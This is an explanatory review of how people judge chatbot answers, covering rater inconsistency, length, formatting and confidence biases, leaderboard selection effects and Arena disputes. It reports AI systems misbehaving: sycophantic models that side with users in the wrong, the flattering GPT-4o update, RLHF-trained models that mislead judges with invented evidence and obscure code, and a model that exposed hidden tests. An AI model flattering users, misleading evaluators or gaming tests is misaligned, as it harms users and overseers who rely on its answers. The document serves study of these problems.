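Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbots' answers out of 100. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated, and in 20% of them the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They then examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt and answer were exactly the same, and judged that in 25 of them the content gave no basis for a stable preference. One person rated the same routine greeting 10, 50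 and 100.

In another 14 cases, the researchers thought people had formed a preference on the spot. One person gave scores of 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A single score from such a person is evidence of what they thought at that moment, but only weak evidence of what they will think next week.

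Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of the inconsistency is systematic, so it doesn't average out as random inconsistency would. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower than the rest. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between inconsistency and lower ratings could be partly arithmetic, since someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The study also doesn't establish that the consistent raters were right.

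### Separating error from taste

An evaluator can find out why people disagree by having them judge the same pairs twice. Suppose the two editors, who agreed on 70 of their 100 pairs, judge the pairs again a month later. If each editor repeats only 72 of their own choices, they agree with each other about as often as with themselves, and most of the disagreement is inconsistency. If each repeats 95 choices and they still agree with each other on only 70, they want different things from an adviser.

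Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used this method on a subject where people expect tastes to differ. They had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. For the artworks, the correlation between a person's two sets of ratings averaged 0.71, but the correlation between different people's ratings was only about 0.2. For faces, the figures were 0.80 and roughly 0.5. Leder and colleagues estimated that private taste accounted for about 75% of taste in abstract art and 40% in faces. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, also found that listeners' preferences were very individual.

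Despite all this private taste, the average ratings of the artworks had a reliability of 0.92. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts that reliability for about 48 people whose ratings correlate at 0.2. So a highly reliable average doesn't show that people have similar tastes.

Error and taste require different responses:

- If the disagreement is error, the publisher should use more editors for each pair, give clearer instructions and exclude anyone who isn't paying attention. The average is then a better estimate than any one editor's verdict.
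- If it is taste, extra editors won't settle it. The publisher should report the groups separately, or decide whose preferences count. It might buy Model A for its crime writers and Model B for its memoirists.

Raters may interpret the same question differently, and repeating the questions won't reveal this. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will answer consistently, and their disagreement will look like a difference in taste. The evaluator can detect the problem by asking raters how they interpreted the question, and fix it by rewording the question.

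Some disagreement arises because people weigh qualities differently, such as originality and coherence in stories. Reviewers for ICLR, a large AI conference, score each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation, and then give an overall rating. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) estimated how the reviewers as a group combined the three scores into a rating. If every reviewer had combined them that way, nearly 16% of the decisions for the 2026 conference would have been different. This estimate relies on a simplified model of how the conference makes decisions, but it suggests that a paper's chances of acceptance depend substantially on which reviewers it gets.

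Disagreement about chatbot answers often involves taste. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined examples from two datasets by hand and found that people disagreed about formatting, matters of personal taste, and whether and how a model should refuse a request. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the different views can't all be right.

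### HUMAINE and differences between groups

If preferences differ between groups of people, a model's rank will depend on who votes. HUMAINE, presented in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), is the largest attempt so far to measure this with a recruited panel. The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. They set quotas for 22 demographic groups, defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation within each country, and weighted the results to match the census.

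Each participant chose a topic and chatted with two unnamed models at once for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or called a tie on five criteria: task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, trust and safety, and overall preference. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the differences between groups will stay relevant longer than the ranking.

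Petrova and colleagues compared each model's rank within a group with its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older group.

Some of this movement is noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart. But noise should affect the political and ethnic comparisons too, so it probably doesn't explain why ranks moved about twice as far with age. Participants also chose their own topics, which complicates the comparison more than noise does. Older people may have ranked Magistral lower because they asked about different things, even if they would have agreed with younger people about the same answers. Since no two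 people judged the same conversation, the study can't measure how often two people of the same age would agree.

The five questions also differed in how often participants declared a tie, from 10% of judgments on the overall winner to 65% on trust and safety. The models may have been about equally trustworthy, or the conversations may have revealed too little to tell them apart. Over 70% of the conversations were requests for information, and a chat about sport or cooking rarely gives a model the chance to do anything unsafe. Petrova and colleagues recommend testing safety with scenarios designed for it.

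All three researchers work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants. Prolific sells access to panels like this one, so it has a commercial interest in showing that votes from volunteers are misleading. It has released the data, so others can check the analysis. The results are good evidence that age matters when choosing a panel in these two countries, but they don't show how preferences vary elsewhere.

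### Experts and ordinary readers

Psychologists who study creativity have long relied on expert judges. The psychologist Teresa Amabile described the usual method, the consensual assessment technique, in 1982. Several experts in a field rate the creativity of the same set of poems, collages or stories. Each expert works independently and without a rubric, rating the pieces relative to one another by their own sense of what is creative. If the ratings agree well enough, the researcher averages them.

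The Consensual Assessment Technique relies on experts' implicit evaluations and checks their reliability. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, report that reliabilities typically exceed 0.70. Cseh and Jeffries, in their critical review *A scattered CAT*, write that details of the procedure can affect them.

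Experts are expensive, so Kaufman and colleagues tested whether students could replace them. They collected 205 very short science fiction poems and had 10 published poets and 106 students rate them. The students' average rating was more reliable than the poets' (0.94 versus 0.80), but only because there were so many students. For a panel of ten students, the reliability was 0.58.

The two groups' averages had a correlation of just 0.22. Both averages were reliable, so random error explains little of the disagreement. The students agreed among themselves on a standard that differed from the poets'. Novices and experts agreed more closely on short stories by students, where their average ratings had a correlation of 0.71. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, suggest that people with some training may be a reasonable compromise, which for the publisher could mean editorial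 assistants.

Agreement among the poets doesn't prove that they were right, as Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge. Experts can share a prejudice. The technique assumes that experts decide what counts as creative in their field, which is more convincing for nuclear engineering than for films. In the researchers' example, a studio that wants to predict ticket sales may learn more from an award the public votes for than from the Academy Awards.

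Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) found that experts and general readers preferred different writers. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, they had 28 people with graduate training in creative writing, and three AI models, write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. These 28 experts and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and nobody judged their own work.

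When the models had only a prompt with instructions and sample passages, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers preferred the AI's. Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, and both groups preferred its writing to the human writing.

| Who judged writing quality | Chose the AI passage, prompt only | Chose the AI passage, after extra training | Kappa within the group, before and after |
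|---|---|---|---|
| Expert readers | about 27% | 58% | 0.41, then 0.67 |
| General readers | about 57% | 70% | 0.08, then 0.12 |

The paper mainly reports odds ratios, which make these preferences look more extreme than percentages do. Its ratio of 0.13 for the experts is the AI passage's odds of winning divided by the human passage's odds, which is equivalent to the 27% in the table.

The models are old, and the experts were judging work by their peers, so they may have favored a style that writing programs teach. The more lasting result is that the general readers leaned towards AI writing as a group but barely agreed about individual passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected low agreement because ordinary readers have diverse tastes. That is plausible, but a kappa of 0.08 could also come from readers who would have answered differently the next day. Having them judge some pairs twice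 would help separate the two explanations.

The distinction matters to the publisher, whose customers are mostly general readers. If these readers share a preference and their choices differ mostly because of noise, the publisher can follow the average choice. If their tastes differ in stable ways, an adviser that makes every book more like the average reader's favorite could leave many of them worse off.

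## What raters reward besides quality

People can agree on which answer is better while responding to something other than the ability the evaluator wants to measure. The writers who preferred Model B's comments may have liked that they were longer, sounded more certain or praised the draft. The best way to find out is to change one feature of an answer, keep the rest the same and see whether people's choices change. This is hard for length because a longer answer usually contains more. Much of the evidence therefore comes from comparing answers that won with answers that lost.

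### Length and formatting

The French government runs Compar:IA, a voting site similar to Arena. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 of its votes on 116 models. The study counted only the text on the screen when the person voted, and added measures of presentation to the Bradley–Terry model, as Arena's style control does.

Of the formatting features, bold text had the strongest link to winning. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 27% higher odds of winning. But answers with a lot of bold text also tend to be long and full of lists, so a calculation that includes only bold text also picks up the effects of those features. The figure fell to 19% when the researchers accounted for headers, lists, emoji and code blocks, and to 11% when they also accounted for length and vocabulary.

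An 11% increase in the odds would raise an evenly matched model's share of the votes from 50% to about 52.6%. That is a gain of 18 rating points, more than twice the gap between Arena's top two text models in November 2026. Presentation therefore has a small effect on any one vote but could easily decide which of two closely rated models ranks higher.

Length mattered much more among short answers. One standard deviation of extra length went with 45% higher odds of winning when the answers were shorter than the median, but only 6% when they were longer. This would make sense if people want complete answers, since extra text often fills a gap in a short answer but seldom in a long one. Varied vocabulary had a stronger link to winning (17%) than bold text did, but it may partly reflect more specific answers.

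Bold text had a much weaker link to winning among people who continued the conversation before voting (3%) than among those who voted after one answer (16%). The link with vocabulary barely changed. Perhaps bold text makes a good first impression that fades as people read on. But users choose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *compar:IA* (2026), the site's own paper, acknowledges that some users may not read both answers carefully and may think better of an answer that appears faster.

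In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three levels of quality and asked practising lawyers to compare them. The lawyers preferred the document that was meant to be better 67% of the time. However, that document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so the lawyers may have been choosing based on length.

To separate the two, the researchers had the model write longer versions of the weaker documents. If the excellent document had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 1,800. Twelve of the lawyers then repeated 300 of their comparisons with the new versions. They picked the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally.

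A simple calculation separates the effect of length from the effect of everything else in the original result. It assumes that being longer adds as many percentage points to a document's win rate as being shorter takes away. At equal length, the excellent document would then win 57% of the time, the midpoint of the two results. Of its original 20.3-point advantage over chance, 13.3 points came from length and 7 from everything else. The estimate is imprecise, and the share of the advantage that didn't come from length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

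Yang and colleagues point out that the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, which would have improved the weaker documents. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the lawyers were fooled. It does show that an evaluator who doesn't control for length can't tell whether such votes reflect better analysis or length alone.

Other evidence on length is mixed. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that, in one set of human preferences, the chosen answers were only slightly longer on average, and that length, sentiment and politeness each had a limited influence. In an example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), most people preferred an answer with specific technical details to one that listed broad, superficial points. But *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers to medical questions were longer, and that preference ratings were negatively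 associated with the qualities most important for safety.

### Confident tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone makes mistakes harder to notice. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. One group of paid raters scored the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5, and a second group looked for specific kinds of error. The researchers also checked 300 answers for each kind of error themselves.

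The raters missed some factual errors in every type of answer, but missed more in the assertive ones. They also reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

A third group rated how assertive each answer was, and their ratings correlated with the quality scores at 0.68. This may be partly because good answers naturally sound assertive. The hidden instructions are better evidence of cause and effect. Answers written under the assertive instructions got slightly higher quality scores than ordinary ones, and the cautious answers got the lowest scores. But the cautious instructions also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and raters strongly dislike refusals. In a separate test on 900 answers, a refusal lowered the overall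 score far more than a factual error did.

Even when raters are asked specifically about facts, other flaws in an answer can still affect their judgment. To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them answers that the model had written for different requests. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they were also more likely to mark them as factually wrong, even though the instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. This resembles the halo effect that Thorndike found in officers' ratings of soldiers.

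The researchers knew what they were testing when they checked the answers, and the models are long obsolete. But the result is about how people read, so it probably depends less on the models' age than a ranking of the models would.

### Flattery

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is in eleven AI models. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

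The researchers then tested how people respond to this kind of support. They asked 800 people to recall a real conflict from their lives and discuss it with an AI model for eight rounds. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), everyone talked to GPT-4o, but half got a version instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other half got one instructed to treat them as the opposite.

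On seven-point scales, people who got the approving version rated its answers about half a point higher in quality. They also trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. But they were about one point more certain that they had been in the right, and half a point less willing to apologize or make amends.

The approving version may sometimes have been correct, since nobody knew who was at fault in these conflicts. A person who had behaved well would be right to give a low mark to a model that condemned them. Two related experiments with 1,605 people answer most of this objection. Each participant imagined being the person whom the Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, and read either an approving or a disapproving reply. The approving reply still received higher ratings, by 0.6 points in one experiment and 0.9 in the other. Before rating the reply,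 participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read the disapproving reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the approving one.

The experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones, so they don't show whether people would prefer flattery to a balanced answer. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which made a neutral comparison difficult. Each person also saw only one kind of reply. People might notice the flattery more easily if they saw both kinds side by side, as in a preference vote.

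The publisher can check for flattery by having writers vote on comments about their own drafts and about other writers' drafts. If Model B wins 60% of the votes on writers' own drafts but only 45% on other people's, writers probably like its comments partly because the comments are kind to them. Writers also know their own drafts better, which could explain some of the difference, so the publisher should read the comments as well as count the votes.

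### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had released and withdrawn a sycophantic model before Cheng and colleagues published their results. The model was an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

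OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

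OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although several were more concerned about its tone and style.

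OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and the testers' impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the earlier version the next day. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

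A larger user trial would probably not have helped, because more people would have responded just as favourably to the same flattery. OpenAI needed a test that measured sycophancy directly, and it said it would add one to its release process. It also said it would block a release based on testers' impressions, even when the metrics looked good.

The episode is good evidence that experts can notice a problem before anyone has a test for it. It is weaker evidence that their impressions should always prevail, since OpenAI didn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. OpenAI also didn't publish figures that separate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from those of the other changes.

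### Errors the rater cannot see

Raters can't penalize mistakes they don't notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve of, makes the model's mistakes harder to notice.

In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether the model was right. They had three minutes for each question or ten minutes for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

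The researchers tried two reward signals for the reading task, one from a model trained to predict Arena votes and the other from a model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended on passing two simple tests that imitated how people in a pilot study had checked programs.

| Task and reward signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that people accepted, before training | After training |
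|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the model was trained, people approved of more of its answers, but the proportion of correct answers barely changed. In the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. In the programming task, it wrote code that was hard to follow, so the students judging it had to rely on a few tests of their own, which faulty programs often passed.

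When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often. That suggests the original reward caused the problem, rather than training in general. The models were small even for 2024, and judges with more time would presumably have caught more mistakes. Still, these judges had money at stake and usually used all the time allowed for the reading questions, while volunteers on a voting site have less reason to check answers.

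### Arena's factuality ranking

In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. The standard leaderboard still uses votes alone, so users have to switch the new ranking on. Arena produces it in five steps.

1. It draws a random sample of battles. The first version used about 130,000 from Text Arena and 40,000 from Search Arena, where models can look things up.
2. It splits each answer into individual claims and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. A president's age qualifies, but an opinion about the president's performance doesn't.
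3. AI agents search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of verified claims.
4. It averages the probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average wins the factual comparison, and a larger difference counts as a stronger win.
5. It fits one set of ratings to the votes and the factual comparisons together, with a default weight of 75% for votes and 25% for facts.

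For example, one answer might make five claims with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30, while the other makes two claims, both at 0.95. The averages are 0.80 and 0.95, so the second answer wins, although the first contains twice as many claims that are probably true.

With only two models, the last step amounts to a weighted average. If Model A won 60% of the votes but the equivalent of 40% of the factual comparisons, its combined share would be 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%, and its lead would shrink from 70 rating points to 35.

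Arena checked over 2 million claims and judged 87% of those in Text Arena and 89% of those in Search Arena to be true. Text Arena answers averaged about five checkable claims each, so roughly two claims were false for every three answers. Not all of these errors would matter to a user, since Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes the checking as "very pedantic".

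Models' factuality correlated positively but weakly with their preference ratings, so a high rating is poor evidence that a model gets its facts right. The correlation may be weak because voters seldom check facts, but there are other possible explanations. Most claims were true, so there may have been little difference between models for voters to notice. A model that avoids making claims also does well on factuality and badly with voters, which weakens the correlation even if voters care about accuracy. When factuality was given more weight, OpenAI's GPT models tended to rise or stay level, while Anthropic's Claude models tended to fall or stay level.

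The ranking covers only part of an answer's correctness. About 24% of Text Arena battles contained no checkable claims in either answer, so they don't affect the factual part of the ranking. The method skips opinions and fiction, and it can't check claims about the conversation itself, such as a model's statement that it ran some tests. An answer can also mislead without making a false claim, by leaving out something important or drawing the wrong conclusion from true facts.

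Another problem with averaging is that every claim counts equally, so a wrong dose lowers the average no more than a wrong publication date. A model can also protect its score by making fewer claims. If only one of two answers makes checkable claims, Arena records a tie when those claims are mostly true and a loss for that answer when they are mostly false. An answer with no checkable claims therefore never loses the factual comparison. Arena relies on the votes to penalize unhelpful answers, which is one reason it doesn't set the factual weight to 100%.

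Arena chose the 25% weight using its own judgment about how to balance the two, and a different weight would produce a different ranking. A hospital might reasonably want a higher weight. The factual part would be of little use to the publisher at any weight, because no one can look up whether a chapter drags.

### Whether style is part of quality

Arena considers it reasonable for voters to reward style, because it sees good communication as essential in a chatbot. It worries about polished answers whose errors go unnoticed. Its factuality ranking is meant to measure those errors directly, while style control adjusts for the presentation that might hide them. Arena's point about communication is a good argument against treating every effect of style as bias, since a correct explanation is not much use to someone who can't follow it.

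Adjusting for style can change a model's rank substantially. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard of French votes, switching on style control in July 2026 moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. The adjusted ranking may look more plausible, but mainly to people who already expected GPT-5.3 to do well.

Zilinskas and colleagues looked for independent evidence by comparing their rankings with benchmark results. For the 38 models that also appeared in Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, the unadjusted ranking correlated at 0.72 with the index. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.70, and adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.64. The formatting adjustment also lowered the correlation with six other benchmarks, although chance could explain all seven differences. So there is no sign that adjusting for style improved the ranking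 of capability. These benchmarks mostly reward correct answers and give no credit for explaining them well, so even a clear improvement would not have shown that the effect of style is only bias.

Whether an adjustment removes bias or quality depends on whether the feature helps the reader. If an answer would be just as useful without its bold text, votes for the bold text are bias to an evaluator measuring usefulness. This may be true of translation, where the French votes showed no clear benefit from bold text. Numbered steps in a recipe, however, help the cook keep their place, so adjusting for lists would penalize a model for doing something useful.

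The same reasoning applies to tone. Confidence is helpful when a model sounds certain only about things it usually gets right, because the reader then knows what to check. If it sounds equally certain about everything, the reader can't use its tone to decide what to check. Praise is useful if it shows a writer what to keep or encourages them to continue, but not if it hides the draft's main problem.

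Votes alone can't separate these cases. The publisher could remove the headings and bold text from copies of 60 sets of Model A's comments, leaving the words the same. If editors prefer the formatted version 65% of the time, formatting affects their votes. The publisher can then randomly assign writers to receive one version or the other and count how many of the problems they fix. If the two groups fix about the same number, it makes sense to adjust the votes for formatting. If writers with the formatted comments fix more, the adjustment would remove credit for something that makes Model A a good adviser.

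## What happens when developers aim at the score

If voters favour bold text and agreeable answers, a developer who wants a higher rating can train a model to produce them. This is an example of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control.

The law applies because every score depends partly on things other than the ability it is meant to measure. Model B found 74% of the faults that the publisher planted in short passages. Suppose its developer learns what the test contains and trains B on thousands of passages with wrong eye colours, clashing dates and missing verbs, and B's score rises to 93%. B has become better at finding those three faults, which is useful, but its advice on structure has not improved. The score is no longer fair evidence of how carefully a model reads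 a draft.

Aiming at a test can also improve the ability it is meant to measure. Training on automatically tested programming problems, for example, has made models better at programming. To find out how much of a gain is real, an evaluator needs new tasks that the developer didn't aim at.

A score can rise without the ability in four main ways:

| Route | On a benchmark | In a preference vote |
|---|---|---|
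| Choosing the best of many attempts | Run several versions of a model and report the highest score | Test several versions in private and publish the highest rating |
| Tuning to the test's tastes | Practise the test's format and favourite topics | Write longer, friendlier, more heavily formatted answers |
| Training on its data | Train on leaked items | Train on past prompts and votes |
| Exploiting the grader | Write code that reveals the hidden tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for METR | Argue so well for a wrong answer that the voter accepts it |

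Researchers have shown that outsiders can also shift a site's rankings by voting dishonestly if they can tell which model wrote an answer. LMArena tries to prevent this with bot checks, a daily limit on votes from each IP address, and a delay before each leaderboard update so that staff can deal with problems by hand.

### Choosing the best of ten

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model that are equally good, each with a true rating of 1,400. About 1,200 votes against similar opponents would give each measured rating a standard error of 10 points. By luck, one version might come out at 1,391 and another at 1,412. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest rating will be about 15 points too high. The developer publishes that rating, 1,415, without disclosing the other nine.

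The excess grows slowly with the number of versions, from about 6 points for two versions to 20 for 27 and 22 for 50. Collecting more votes helps more, since quadrupling the votes on each version would halve the excess.

The same thing happens on benchmarks. If the scores of ten versions have independent errors, with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, as on a test with 200 items, the best score will be about 4 points too high. The real excess is usually smaller because every version answers the same items, so their errors are correlated.

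Luck in the first round of votes doesn't carry over to the next. If the developer's chosen version received 1,200 new votes, its score from those votes alone would be about 1,400. Pooling them with the original 1,200 would leave its score about 8 points too high, half the original excess.

Versions usually differ in quality as well. If their true ratings also had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best measured rating would be about 22 points above the average. Half of that gap would be luck and half real improvement, and developers would need more votes to tell them apart.

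### Private versions on Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Arena of letting a few companies choose the best of many versions of a model. They combined data on 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this.

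"The Leaderboard Illusion" uses about 5,800 battles collected from Chatbot Arena in early 2025 to identify unreleased models. It lists 27 private versions from Meta before the launch of Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images. Developers saw the ratings of all their private versions but didn't have to publish them.

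LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* did not deny the private testing. The company said that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It had helped Cohere itself test nine such models. But it also promised to state explicitly that developers could test several versions at once, so the old policy had evidently not made this clear.

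The two sides disagreed most about how much a developer could gain. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures from their simulation, about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the researchers drew ratings from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread, and the spread determines the estimated gain. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the technical part of LMArena's reply, adds that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between versions, and helping developers find their best version is one purpose of a benchmark.

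In its own simulation of 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, LMArena found a gain of around 11 points. That fits the arithmetic above if each rating had a standard error of about 5 points, which is plausible for 3,000 votes. The gain is far below 100 points but still larger than the gap between Arena's top two text models.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, so chance could explain the difference. The criticism still holds, because a developer who sees both ratings and publishes the higher one benefits from chance differences. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is slightly larger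 than its margin of error, so part of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

### Unequal access to data

Each battle also gives a developer an example of what Arena's users ask. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt the site sends it. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request at most 20% of the data on that model.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received a combined 29.7%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Private versions also bring in more prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one private version to three.

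LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, and that the paper's figure of about 9% left out models such as Llama and Gemma. The figures differ mostly because the paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models raises it to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. Under either definition, two companies received about two-fifths of the data.

LMArena said it shows the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use. According to the site's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, weighting the votes keeps this from biasing the ratings. But the companies that make those models still get more prompts to learn from.

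The paper's complaint about retired models has held up better. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its public code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps its old results while the prompts change. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so being good at Russian would have done little to raise a retired model's score. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of the others.

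### Training on Arena's data

To estimate how much the data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. The copies differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena: none, 30% or 70%. Each answered 500 prompts from ArenaHard, a fixed set of difficult questions that Arena's users had asked. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model.

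| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper reports the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%, which would be about 205 rating points. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a static test marked by an AI judge, with no human votes, so the experiment does not show a gain of that size on Arena itself.

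This objection is sound. Singh and colleagues defend ArenaHard by citing its 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings, but a correlation across existing models may not hold for a model trained on this kind of data, and Goodhart's law gives a reason to expect that it won't. GPT-4o may also have given the new answers credit for features that people would not like.

The experiment is still decent evidence that training on Arena data helps with Arena's prompts, because the copies trained on more of it did better under the same conditions. Repeated prompts would also help these models, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. It is less clear whether this counts as overfitting. Singh and colleagues point to the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gain was narrow, but a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge would not detect an improvement in conversation.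 A model trained on more real requests may just be better at answering them.

### What Arena changed

In May 2025, LMArena rewrote its policy to state that all developers could test several versions before release. If a developer had tested more than ten at once, LMArena marked the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Testing exactly ten versions did not trigger this label, even though the best version's rating could easily be 15 points too high.

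Arena's current policy is stricter. It marks the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. How much this helps depends on whether Arena still counts the old votes. If it combines 2,000 new votes with 3,000 old ones, three-fifths of the selection effect remains.

Arena also began keeping a public list of retired models. In May 2025 it promised to release every vote behind the leaderboard from July onwards, so that anyone could reproduce the ratings. The current policy no longer includes that promise and mentions only "a fraction of the data".

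Arena has not adopted the paper's two main recommendations, which were to publish the scores of all private versions and to limit each developer to a few at a time, such as three. Developers can still test several versions and withdraw any of them, so they can still choose the best one, though a warning label appears for a while after the release.

### Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised the larger one, Maverick, with an LMArena rating of 1,417 from an "experimental chat version". That rating put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the version people could download was different. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta's materials described the version on LMArena as "optimized for conversationality".

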